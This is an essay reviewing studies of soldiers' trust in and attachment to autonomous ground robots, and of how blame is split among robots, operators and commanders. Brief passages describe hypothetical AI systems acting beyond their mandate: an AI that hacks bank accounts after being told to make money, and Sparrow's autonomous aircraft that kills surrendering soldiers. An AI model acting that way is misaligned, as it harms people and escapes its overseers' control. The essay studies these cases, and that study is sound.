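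Even so, the tests seem inconsistent with the idea that soldiers distrust any robot that picks its own route. The Idaho robots were small, slow and unarmed. Their users had time to think and could choose whichever control mode suited the situation without losing points. At Fort Carson, by contrast, speed mattered and autonomous mode was slow.

### What kind of training helps

Users with more training did not trust the robots more in these trials. The Idaho users trusted their robot with less than 45 minutes of instruction, while the Fort Carson soldiers had much more instruction and did not trust theirs. One reason may be that people learn a machine is unreliable by practicing with it.

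*NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (Chagoya, 2020) describes an experiment that Naval Postgraduate School researchers ran at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, shortly before the pandemic. Marines taught a robot to clear rooms in a virtual game, then watched from a safe room as a real ground robot, small enough for one person to carry, did the task in a mock town. The researchers wanted to know whether Marines who had trained the virtual robot would trust the real one more, since the robot would have learned their preferences and they would have learned its abilities.

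Christian Fitzpatrick, one of the researchers, concluded that Marines would trust a robot more if they took part in its development from the start. Mollie McGuire, who supervised the work, said more cautiously that if the trend continued, it might suggest a link between training time and trust. Chagoya gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is unclear whether the Marines became better at predicting the robot or just fonder of something they had helped to make. Asking them beforehand which rooms the robot would fail to clear would have helped distinguish the two.

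### A questionnaire that measured several things

All these trust ratings depend on the assumption that a soldier's trust in a robot is one quantity that a few questions can measure. The Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey tried to write a better questionnaire for armed robots, because the existing ones came mostly from civilians and young service members with little field experience. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to mock battles and live fire. Their questions compared the machine with a "battle buddy", for instance on whether it would stay concealed, provide covering fire or avoid hitting its own side.

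Mezzacappa and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If the questions all measured trust, most of them should have formed one group, but the analysis produced four. The first was about whether the machine works and follows the plan, the second about negligence and danger, and the third about how the machine compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because its questions were favourable to the machine but counted negatively. The researchers conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, and they suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

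Poor wording may explain the fourth group, but the first three look like real differences. A soldier might expect an armed robot to follow the plan exactly and therefore think it dangerous when the plan goes wrong. Averaging the two answers would make him look neutral. The gunners at Fort Carson gave similarly mixed ratings, with 3.67 for the vehicle's safety and 2.00 for its autonomous capability.

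At the live-fire event, eighteen soldiers flew drones that dropped practice rounds, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Six others trained with an armed four-legged robot, but it malfunctioned, and only four of them managed to adjust its sights and finish a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on soldiers' trust but do not report how much trust fell. Seven years after the first Wingman crews, prototypes were still breaking down before researchers could learn much about what soldiers thought of the robots' choices.

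### How trust spreads within a crew

The gunners at Fort Carson doubted the robot's autonomous driving although they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them, and the ratings fit that idea. Both groups could judge the vehicle's trustworthiness from their own work, and they disagreed about it (operators averaged 1.57 and gunners 3.50). They differed much less about its autonomous capability (1.43 and 2.00), which gunners knew about mainly from what the operators told them. A rough statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the first difference and about 0.5 for the second, but it wrongly treats the 13 answers as coming from 13 people.

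The gunners may instead have formed their opinion by noticing how slowly the robot moved in autonomous mode, or by hearing about the speed limit from an engineer. The crews' conversations might settle the question. Brewer and colleagues transcribed four gunnery runs and used software to count types of words. Words such as "look" and "heard" made up 6 to 8% of the talk in most runs and about 4% in the run with the lowest score, compared with 2.7% in ordinary language. These counts are better evidence about the work of finding targets than about trust. Reading the transcripts for what operators said about the driving, and comparing it with their gunners' later ratings, would be a more direct test.

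It is reasonable for a gunner to trust the operator's judgment of the robot, since the operator knows more about how it drives. Bomb-disposal teams also gave a robot's reputation as much weight as their own experience, so that lesson seems to carry over. But a commander who hears four soldiers say the robot can't be trusted may treat their opinions as four separate pieces of evidence, when three of the soldiers are repeating what happened to one operator on one morning.

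The same problem affects the statistics in a larger study. In *Teaming with a Robot*, Ortiz, Fiorella and colleagues (2010) put 144 soldiers into 36 fire teams, each with three riflemen and a machine gunner. The teams fought simulated battles first with the gunner beside them, then with the gunner in another room, remotely firing a machine gun on a motorised mount. A human still made every choice, although the title calls the weapon a robot. The riflemen's situation changed because their gunner was no longer with them.

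Ratings of teamwork rose slightly among both novices and experienced soldiers. Novices' trust in unmanned systems also rose, from 20.64 points to 21.50, while experienced soldiers' trust did not change significantly. Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge the serious flaw that every team fought first with the gunner present. The teams may have improved with practice. The novices' trust score reached 21.03 after the first round, so nearly half the rise came before their team had fought alongside the remote weapon.

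The analysis also treats the 72 novices as independent, although they worked in 18 teams and may have influenced one another. If $n$ people are in teams of $m$, and the changes in teammates' answers correlate at $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 72 novices count as 45, and the p-value for their rise in trust goes from 0.03 to roughly 0.1. The more trust spreads within a team, the less a large number of soldiers proves.

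Ortiz and colleagues report one average for gunners and riflemen together, so their results do not show whether the person at the controls came to trust the weapon more than the people beside it. Results from the other trials are inconsistent: operators were the most distrustful at Fort Carson, but drivers and gunners at West Point did not differ. A plausible explanation is that trust is lowest in whoever has to deal with the part that fails. At Fort Carson, this was the operator, who had to use the slow autonomous mode and the faulty displays. In the West Point simulator, no hardware broke down for drivers or gunners. If this explanation is right, the gunners at Fort Benning should have been the least trusting, because many faults involved the gun, but Schaefer and colleagues give no ratings by role for that week.

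Soldiers who have little to do with a robot may think less of it than those who operate it. During the gunnery at Fort Carson, the crews of the control vehicles had almost nothing to do with the robots' driving or weapons. On a separate questionnaire about the live fire, scored from 1 to 5, they averaged 2.15 and 2.66, against 2.97 and 3.34 for the robots' own operators and gunners. Some of the questions may have made little sense to people with so little to do. In the Army Research Laboratory's account of the West Point study, the researcher Kristin Schaefer-Lay says that rating scales do not fully explain trust, especially in teams of more than two.

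The people most at risk from a robotic vehicle may be outside its crew. Before one live-fire run at Fort Benning, the robot's driver reversed it with the controls at full sensitivity and nearly hit the safety vehicle. The crews gave feedback every day, but Schaefer and colleagues record no feedback from the people in the safety vehicle.

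## Attachment when the robot is no longer an extension of its operator

Soldiers can be fond of a robot they do not trust, so the low trust ratings at Fort Carson don't show whether soldiers will grow attached to robots that choose their own routes. The bomb-disposal operators Carpenter interviewed gave several reasons for caring about a robot. David felt that it was an extension of his hands. Jed was grateful to a robot for doing work that could have killed him. Brady coaxed his robot along as if it could hear him. There is no reason to expect autonomy to affect self-extension, gratitude and the sense of another being in the same way.

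### Part of the operator

Carpenter drew on an idea from Russell Belk, who argued in *Possessions and the Extended Self* (1988) that people regard some possessions as parts of themselves. An object becomes part of the self when its owner controls and masters it, makes it, knows it thoroughly, or lives close to it for long enough. Losing it then feels like losing part of oneself, which would explain why burglary victims can grieve for things that an insurer will replace. Belk based this account on more than 300 earlier sources, not on an experiment of his own.

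If he is right, autonomy removes one cause of self-extension, the operator's control over the robot's movements, and leaves the others. The operator still knows which way the robot pulls on gravel, and she may have welded its frame and slept beside it in a truck. Self-extension should therefore weaken but not disappear, and it should weaken most in operators who only drive the robot and leave the repairs to others.

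Two experiments in Groom's *Self extension into robots* (2010) bear on this prediction. Groom treats self-extension as an overlap between a person's concepts of self and robot. In the first experiment, published by Groom, Takayama, Ochi and Nass in 2009, 56 people each built a small humanoid or car-shaped Lego robot. Some then operated the robot they had built, and the rest operated an identical one. Self-extension was greater among people who used their own robot, which fits Belk's view that making a thing ties it to its maker. It was also greater with the car than with the humanoid, so a robotic wingman, which looks like a vehicle, has the shape more favourable to self-extension.

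In the second experiment, 96 people dealt with a robot that was autonomous or teleoperated, real or artificial, and in direct view or not. Contrary to the prediction, people extended themselves more into the autonomous robot than into the teleoperated one. If the autonomous and teleoperated groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, which is enough to detect a moderate effect. Groom also found several interactions among the three conditions, so the effect of autonomy may have depended on the other two.

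One explanation is that the people with the autonomous robot still felt in charge. In *Should The Law Punish Robot Tasks Differently?*, an account of Groom's thesis defence, Calo (2010) says that people in her research either teleoperated a robot or gave it spoken instructions. If the spoken instructions went to the autonomous robot, its users decided what it should do without the awkwardness of steering it, which is close to supervised autonomy. Self-extension would then depend on control over the goal, which a wingman's supervisor keeps.

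Another explanation is that people were describing a robot they liked. Most people describe themselves favourably, so a favourable description of a robot will tend to sound like the person giving it. In Groom's results, liking and self-extension rose together in every case: the car, the robot people had built, and the autonomous robot. Self-extension could make people like a robot, or liking could inflate the measure of self-extension. A person might also see much of herself in her dog without feeling that she moves its legs, and that feeling of moving the legs is closer to what David meant about his hands.

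Groom's second experiment is still the most direct evidence here, because it varied the control mode and measured one of the causes of attachment. It is a reason to be less confident that operators will stop identifying with a robot once it drives itself. But it did not measure how operators feel when they lose a robot after working with it for months.

### Going in one's place

A former bomb-disposal robot operator, writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls that the link to the robot regularly failed around buildings and ditches, and the team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. A team that has been through this has an obvious reason to care about a working robot, because it keeps the team leader away from the bomb. That is true whether the operator or the robot picks the route, so the attachment should persist under autonomy.

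In RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026), an officer with the call sign "Witcher", who built up a ground-robot company in Ukraine's 32nd Mechanized Brigade, says that his unit has lost 38 robots, "But that means 38 living people." The one-to-one count is too simple. Some of the robots stopped because of tangled wire or faulty electronics, which would not have killed a soldier on foot. However, he also equates the cargo from some 500 robot missions with 2,500 infantry supply runs, so each lost robot had already spared people many dangerous walks. The comparison still shows clearly enough that he values the robots for the lives they save.

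Strictly speaking, people feel gratitude toward someone who meant to help, and with a teleoperated robot that can be the driver. When there is no driver, soldiers might feel grateful to the robot, or they might feel only relief that nobody had to go. The premises don't establish which, but they do imply that gratitude depends more on the robot's job than on how it is controlled. A wingman that scouts a road takes the place of a soldier who would otherwise have to walk it, while one that adds a gun to a squad already under fire may not replace anyone, so its crew would have less to be grateful for.

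### The sense of another being

People readily see purpose in things that seem to move by themselves. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the movements as the actions of living beings, usually people.

Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, applies a similar idea to robots. A robotic vacuum cleaner can seem like an agent as it moves around the house with a pet chasing it. But when someone drives such a robot by remote control, it can seem more like a part of the driver. Takayama distinguishes these in-the-moment impressions from what people believe on reflection, when they know that the robot is neither an agent nor a part of them. This distinction makes sense of Jed's contradictory descriptions of his robot.

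If people attribute a mind to a robot when they can't see what makes it move, a robot that chooses its own turns should seem more like a being to the person who used to drive it. Onlookers should notice less change, since even a teleoperated robot could look independent to them, as it did to Jed. Autonomy should therefore make the operator's feelings more like those of colleagues who had only watched the robot.

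Caring what happens to something takes more than seeing a purpose in it. People can see a triangle chase a circle without being fond of the triangle. The Pepper experiment provides little evidence about attachment. Its only positive result, which is doubtful, was that people rated a supposedly autonomous robot more sincere, and they can think a robot sincere without caring what happens to it.

How a robot is introduced to people may matter as much as how it moves. In *Designing Man's New Best Friend* (de Visser, Topoglu and colleagues, 2022), 29 people gave commands to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Those introduced to it as a puppy praised it more and used its name more often than those introduced to it as a robot. Crews may therefore show more affection for a robotic wingman if the army presents it as a new recruit rather than as a vehicle.

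The most defensible prediction is that a supervisor's sense of the robot as another being grows when it begins to make its own choices. It is unclear whether that sense will last into the second year. After watching the robot stop at the same painted line forty times, she may come to see a software fault where she first saw caution, or she may just as easily start calling it stubborn.

### The working dog

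When a dog searches a road for explosives, the handler chooses the road, but the dog chooses its path by scent and the handler follows. A robot under supervised autonomy chooses its path in much the same way. Handlers love these dogs and trust them with their lives, yet still send them ahead. So people can become deeply attached to a teammate whose movements they do not control, and the attachment need not stop them from putting it in danger. Unless dogs differ from robots in some relevant way, this is evidence against expecting autonomy to end attachment to a robot, or attachment to end the robot's usefulness.

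Knefel, in *Future Soldiers Will Fight Alongside War Machines, but Present Soldiers Want Dogs*, calls Marine dog teams the best available model for bonds between soldiers and machines, but adds that dogs have much more in common with humans than robots do. Most research comparing dogs with robots is not about love. Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, set out a continuum of what human-animal teams can do to guide the design of the next generation of robots. Billings, Schaefer and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust*, reviewed the evidence on trust for the US Army. A robot could search as well as a dog and obey as reliably, and so move far along the continuum that Phillips and colleagues describe, without gaining what makes a handler love her dog.

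A robotic wingman would lack, among other things, affection for its crew. A dog is glad to see its handler, and people and dogs have had thousands of years to become good at reading each other. Lum (2023) observes in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* that even machines that can work out the right action often lack the social intelligence to carry it out appropriately, so people get frustrated and dismiss them. A designer could make a wingman imitate a dog's greeting when its crew appeared, and that might work for a while, as the puppy story did with Aibo, but the crew would be responding to a display.

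A dog can also be hurt, so a handler who hesitates to send hers into a minefield has a moral reason to hesitate as well as affection for the dog. There is no good reason to think that today's ground robots suffer when a mine destroys them, so an operator's affection for a robot lacks that moral support, and an officer can reasonably ask her to set it aside.

Dogs and robots also differ in what counts as the same individual. When a dog dies, nothing can replace it, even if the next dog is better at the job. When a mine destroys an autonomous robot, the workshop can load the same software into a new hull, and the new robot will choose its routes as the old one did. A crew that loved the way the robot behaved would have lost rather little. A software update, by contrast, changes the behaviour but keeps the hull. Dog handlers never face either situation, so their experience can't show how crews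 would react.

A squad would move into danger with its wingman, much as a handler walks a few steps behind her dog. A bomb-disposal operator, by contrast, stays behind while the robot goes forward. If shared danger creates part of the bond, that part could be stronger with wingmen than anything Carpenter's interviewees described, whether a person or software is steering.

### Would soldiers hold a robot back?

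The practical worry about attachment is that a soldier will hesitate to risk a robot she likes. Carpenter's interviewees denied that this happened. The main behavioural evidence against them comes from a simulation described by the University of South Australia (2019), in which people carried out a range of tasks with either a robot presented as more like a person or one without such features. Teams with the personified robot were 12% less likely to risk its destruction. They achieved about as much overall as the other teams, but did so by working harder and accepting more danger to themselves.

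Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) call these results preliminary in their conference paper, *Band of brothers and bolts*. The 12% could also be either a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If teams with the plain robot risked it half the time, teams with the personified one may have done so 44% of the time or 38%. And participants accepted danger only to a simulated self. Still, Wen and colleagues recorded what people did during the tasks, whereas Carpenter had to rely on what people remembered doing.

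The denials and the simulation may both be right, because they concern different choices. Suppose attachment adds a sentimental value $s$ to a robot's replacement value $R$. If a mission destroys the robot with probability $q$ and brings a benefit $B$, the operator will send it when

$$q(R+s) < B.$$

If a robot is worth 100 points and has a one-in-four chance of being lost on a mission worth 30, the expected loss is 25 points. Without attachment, the operator sends it. If her fondness adds 40 points to the robot's value, the expected loss rises to 35, and she finds a reason to wait.

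Now suppose that either the robot or a soldier has to go, that both would run the same risk, and that the soldier's life counts for 10,000 points. The operator's fondness for the robot would have to be worth 9,900 points before she sent the soldier. These figures are invented, but almost any reasonable ones give the same result. An operator can therefore truthfully say, as Brady did, that she would always send a robot before a person, and still hold back a favourite when the choice is between robots or when the mission could wait. Bomb-disposal work offers many easy choices between a robot and a person, but a wingman's supervisor will face more close decisions, such as whether one more look behind a farmhouse is worth the risk.

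The simulation changed how people perceived the robot but not who controlled it. Autonomy might have a similar effect if it strengthens people's sense that the robot is another being, but the 12% figure does not show that it would.

Attachment may also help a team. The University of Michigan's *Humans and robots* describes an experiment with 114 people in 57 teams, each with two people and two robots. Teams with a stronger emotional attachment to their robots performed better, and the researcher Sangseok You concludes that organisations should encourage such attachment. But good performance may also have made people fonder of their robots. The experiment also used a laboratory task in which no team had to decide whether to let a robot be blown up.

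### Robot crews in Ukraine

Ukrainian units now use ground robots on a larger scale than bomb-disposal teams ever did. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report published in the Jerusalem Post in September 2026, cites more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions in roughly the first half of the year. The crews' remarks about their machines are as mixed as those Carpenter heard.

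Pavlo, who commands a robot unit in the 24th Mechanized Brigade, lost a vehicle when it fell into a dam while carrying a wounded man. Soldiers from another position then picked the man up. In ArmyInform's *Human life is more important than a piece of metal* (2026), Pavlo says that it hurts to lose a vehicle "when you put your soul into it" and spend the whole day with it, but that a life matters more. He gives the same reasons as Belk, effort and time, and neither depends on who steers. Witcher's men likewise cut up the chassis of new robots, weld on protection and write software for them, and a robot that drove itself would need at least as much work.

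Others deny any feeling for the robots. The Reuters report on the robot unit NC13 includes the remark that "we don't need to feel for them", because each robot is a hunk of iron. Mykola Zinkevych, a junior lieutenant in the same army corps, told the Deccan Herald that "robots don't bleed". According to UNITED24 Media, the co-founder of the manufacturer RoverTech calls his machines both "Iron Cossacks", which suggests companions, and "avatars", which suggests extensions of the operator. He also sells the robots, so these names may partly be marketing.

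Crews' efforts to recover robots look like much stronger evidence of attachment. According to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walk several kilometres under the threat of drone attack to reach a robot stuck in mud. Litnarovych, in *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their "Wounded" Robot Comrade From the Frontline*, reports that an airborne brigade calls its robots "brothers-in-arms" and says it does not leave damaged ones behind. Witcher told RBC-Ukraine that Russian forces sometimes land an explosive drone beside a disabled robot and wait for the crew to come.

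But the crews also have practical reasons to take these risks. ArmyInform reports that a robot costs about a million hryvnias, and units have to wait for new ones. Without a robot, somebody may have to carry water to the front on foot. In the same statement, the airborne brigade calls the robots expensive and often expendable.

One of Witcher's stories helps distinguish the two motives. He and two comrades went out to two robots that had broken down on the way to a wounded soldier. When they could not get a robot moving again, they cut off the cameras and the Starlink satellite terminal and left the rest, as people do with valuable equipment. Later, Witcher suggested that one of the men, whose legs were failing, stay with the gear and wait for a vehicle. The man refused because the three had come together and would leave together, a principle he didn't extend to the robots.

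Attachment could nevertheless do the most harm during recovery. Sending a robot instead of a soldier is an easy choice, but recovering one puts soldiers in danger. With the same invented values, a 1% chance of losing a soldier is an expected loss of 100 points, exactly what the robot is worth, so a little fondness is enough to tip the decision toward recovery. Witcher's unit sensibly guards against this by inspecting the site with a drone before anyone goes, and it left one robot for two days before recovering it.

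None of these reports shows how autonomy affects attachment. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* describes the Ukrainian aim as a high level of automation in which a human operator still makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate. The 33rd Brigade's operator drives with a remote control and a grainy picture from the front camera. Neither Carpenter's interviews nor the Ukrainian accounts compare how soldiers feel about losing a robot they drove with how they feel about losing one that drove itself. Groom's second experiment did compare control modes, but it measured self-extension, and no robot was lost in action.

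Crews may have little time to become attached to a robot. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, reports that robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four, because of mines and explosive drones. If the risk is the same on every mission, a robot with an average life of 13 missions has a 45% chance of surviving ten. With an average life of three and a half, the chance is about 3%. Brady had four months to learn a robot's quirks, and few crews near Kupiansk will get that long. Only the parts that a crew can move to the next robot last longer. One Starlink terminal can outlast three robots, by Witcher's account, and learned driving software could outlast any number of them. If crews come to feel that the software is the robot, they could grow attached to something that survives the loss of each machine.

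## Whom people blame and who should answer

When a job went badly, bomb-disposal teams questioned the operator's skill first, which made sense because the operator had chosen the robot's every movement. If a robot that picks its own route has an accident, the person at the screen may have only been watching. People may still blame her, whether or not she should answer for it.

### Operating a robot and watching one

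Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan gave 164 people written accounts of workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. In some, the human operated the robot, and in others the robot was autonomous and the human only monitored it. According to NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, readers usually blamed a human who operated the robot, but blamed the robot when the human only monitored it.

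The researchers' abstract reports a less dramatic result. Overall, readers blamed humans most, then robots, then the surroundings. They blamed a non-autonomous robot almost as little as the surroundings. When the robot was autonomous, they still blamed the human, but they blamed the robot almost as much.

The accounts changed the human's job along with the robot's. Someone who only monitors has done less to cause an accident than someone who steers, so readers may have been responding to the human's smaller role as much as to the robot's larger one. Readers also had to divide the blame among three candidates. If the total was fixed, giving the robot more blame left less for the other two, even when a reader thought the robot and the human were both badly at fault.

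### A girl killed in a raid

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this problem by asking for separate ratings. In their first experiment, 145 people read short reports of accidents. In one, a worker was repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod went through his shoulder. Depending on the version, either an "autonomous fabrication robot" or a "fabrication machine" had been moving the rod. The reports were otherwise identical. Calling the machine an autonomous robot raised the blame it received by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Blame for the manager in charge of safety rose by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

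In a second experiment, with 143 people, participants again blamed the robot more (by 0.35 points). They thought autonomous robots were somewhat better than machines at things like planning and self-control. They attributed almost no feelings to either, but still put some blame on the robot.

The third experiment is the closest to a robotic wingman. Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about an armed humanoid robot on a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer orders a technical operator to deploy it. In circumstances that are "not fully clear", the robot fires its machine gun, and the team finds two dead men and a wounded girl, who later dies. Half the participants had read about a more sophisticated robot, with better sensors and navigation and a different level of human oversight. They then rated how much each party was to blame for what happened to the girl:

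| Blame, from 1 to 7 | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Only the robot's blame changed significantly. Both its averages are below 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards disagreeing that even the sophisticated robot was to blame. Individual answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, and some people may reject the whole idea of blaming a robot. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews work by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents and the rest were not.

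The extra blame people put on the robot seems mostly to have added to their blame of the humans rather than replaced it. People who blamed the robot more did not blame the operator less (correlation 0.003), and they blamed the officer only slightly less (−0.16). But the experiment could have missed a modest shift. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% range for the change in blame on the operator runs from a fall of 0.55 points to a rise of 0.21.

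Dawtry and Callan compared two robots rather than two control modes. The operator doesn't aim the gun and pull the trigger in either version of the story, so the experiment can't show how much blame he would avoid by leaving that to the robot.

### Whether the human's blame falls

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, conclude that people shift blame from a robot's user to the robot. Their 347 participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis uses a new fertilizer that has a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. The simplest version of Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but none for pollution or human health. A more advanced version has those concepts too and forms hypotheses about what people think, and the most advanced version also has something like emotions.

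People blamed the simplest Jarvis much less than the other two, and adding emotions made no further difference. Participants also judged the company's actions as more wrong and more reckless when it used the simplest robot. But the difference in how much they blamed the company fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055), so the main evidence that blame moves away from the user is borderline.

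A simpler possible explanation is that participants were judging the company's choice of robot, not transferring blame. Kneer and Stuart asked how much blame the company deserved for having Jarvis manage the fields, and giving that job to a robot with no concept of human health is a worse decision than giving it to one that has the concept. By the same reasoning, an officer who sends a crude robot through a crowded village deserves more blame than one who sends a capable robot, even if nobody blames either robot. Dawtry and Callan found no such difference for their officer, perhaps because neither of their robots seemed so plainly unfit for its task.

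In Stuart and Kneer's other experiment, 513 people read about a human, a company or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. They blamed all three to a similar degree. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody is hurt, people become wary of letting the responsible humans escape blame. However, in the study with 347 people, the outcome made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot.

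### Blame for failing to do one's part

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a human and a machine each act independently. Across three studies, 628 people read about driving, medicine and military decisions. They blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that party was human or machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

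That looks like the trade-off that was nearly absent from the raid. The two results are consistent if people judge each party by what it was supposed to do. A careful driver who collides with a reckless one has an excuse, partly because the other driver was reckless. A safety manager is supposed to keep workers away from moving machinery whatever controls it, so calling the machine a robot gives him no excuse. On this view, autonomy lowers a human's blame much more when it changes the human's duties than when it only changes how people see the machine.

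An experiment at the University of Washington is consistent with this explanation, although it measured credit instead of blame. Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, showed 80 adults the same video of Robovie, a humanoid robot, helping a man design a miniature rock garden. Half of them read that a hidden experimenter was controlling Robovie's speech, gaze and movement. The others read that Robovie did all this by itself while the experimenter looked after the recording. Participants then rated how much credit each party deserved for the design ideas, from 0 to 6:

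| Credit for ideas | Acting by itself | Under remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Robovie | 3.05 | 1.33 |
| Hidden experimenter | 0.88 | 4.05 |
| Robovie's designer or programmer | 3.98 | 2.75 |

The experimenter received over three points less credit when only observing. Robovie gained 1.72 points and its designer, who was not present, gained 1.23. Dawtry and Callan review studies of self-driving cars that found a similar shift in blame from the driver to the manufacturer. The raid experiment did not measure blame for the robot's manufacturer, so it may have missed the largest increase in blame among the humans involved.

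Unlike Gary's observer, the supervisor of a robotic wingman has a duty to correct the robot, and people would probably hold her to it. But she tells the robot where to go and lets it decide how to get there, and people seem to be fairly lenient towards those who give such orders. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party tells another to make money, and the other independently decides to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the hacker more than the party who gave the order, whether the hacker was the human or the AI.

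Not every result fits. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Whether people blame the machine more or less depends on the comparison, so these experiments are a poor basis for predicting how a platoon will divide blame between a particular operator and a particular robot. They suggest, however, that the platoon's view of the supervisor will depend heavily on whether her job was to catch the mistake.

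### From a questionnaire to a real accident

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who read a story or watched a video and then filled in a questionnaire. Two experiments put people in front of a robot that had wronged someone, and their results conflict.

According to the University of Washington, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a scavenger hunt with the robot Robovie for a $20 prize. Every student found the seven objects needed to win, but Robovie said they had found only five. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame. A researcher in another room was teleoperating Robovie, but the students blamed the robot because they thought it was autonomous.

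Lee, Ruijten, Frank and colleagues (2021) found that people who watched a robot's wrongdoing in an online video might be willing to punish it, but people in the laboratory would neither blame nor punish it. Losing $20 to a robot's miscount may be more annoying than what the laboratory participants experienced. Answers given online do not reliably predict what people will say when the robot is in the room.

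A real military accident would also differ from a scenario in other ways. Experimenters tell readers of a scenario who chose the route, but a platoon would have to find out, and might at first know only that the robot was wrecked and who was holding the controller. The platoon would also know the operator, so its members might defend her as a friend or already think her careless. Opinions about a robot can spread from one or two people through a crew, as they may have done at Fort Carson, and opinions about who caused an accident could spread in the same way.

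Blame in a study differs most from blame in an inquiry in its consequences. A participant can give a robot 3.53 points of blame out of 7 without affecting anyone. An inquiry can reprimand an operator, take her off the job or recommend a prosecution, but it can't do any of this to a robot. Even if everyone in a platoon thinks the robot deserves 40% of the blame and the operator 60%, the operator may receive all of any punishment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* makes a related distinction between moral blame and financial responsibility. It cites a survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

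A unit can also act on its blame without punishing anyone, by choosing not to use the robot. None of these experiments measured whether people did this, or whether an operator lost her job. The ratings are reasonable evidence that people will say an autonomous robot was partly at fault, but poor evidence of what will happen to its operator.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

People's blame may be an unreliable guide to who ought to answer for what a machine does. Some philosophers think that for certain machines, nobody should. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that the manufacturer or operator traditionally answers for a machine's behaviour. But when a machine keeps learning, they cannot in principle predict what it will do, so it is wrong to hold them responsible for it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines,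 which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies this to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error. It knows that they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

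1. An army can fight justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because her orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
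5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow gives two reasons why somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. First, this is the least respect an army owes its enemies, whose families are entitled to know who killed them and why. Second, if nobody were responsible, nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes, and armies would behave worse. He accepts that some accidents of war are nobody's fault, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

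The argument covers fewer robots than its conclusion may suggest. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons with long-range artillery, which sometimes kills the wrong people. The officer who orders the guns to fire accepts that risk and is responsible for the result. A wingman that chooses between two tracks is unpredictable in the same way as a shell, though to a greater degree. It does not revise its own aims, and it could not decide that prisoners are too much of a burden to keep. Sparrow also grants that having a human approve each shot avoids the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects the speed of combat to force humans out of the decision.

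He adds that a fighter pilot may fire at an icon on a screen because software has labelled it hostile. Although the pilot makes the final decision, the software has already made the most important one. A supervisor who approves an armed wingman's shot today based on the wingman's own camera and label is in much the same position.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects the argument as incoherent because the argument assumes a machine that really makes decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow answers that children are like this. A child soldier decides whom to shoot, and nobody fully controls him, yet he is too young to bear full responsibility. This example seems to show that the combination is possible, but it creates a problem for another part of the argument.

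### Negligence and fair risk

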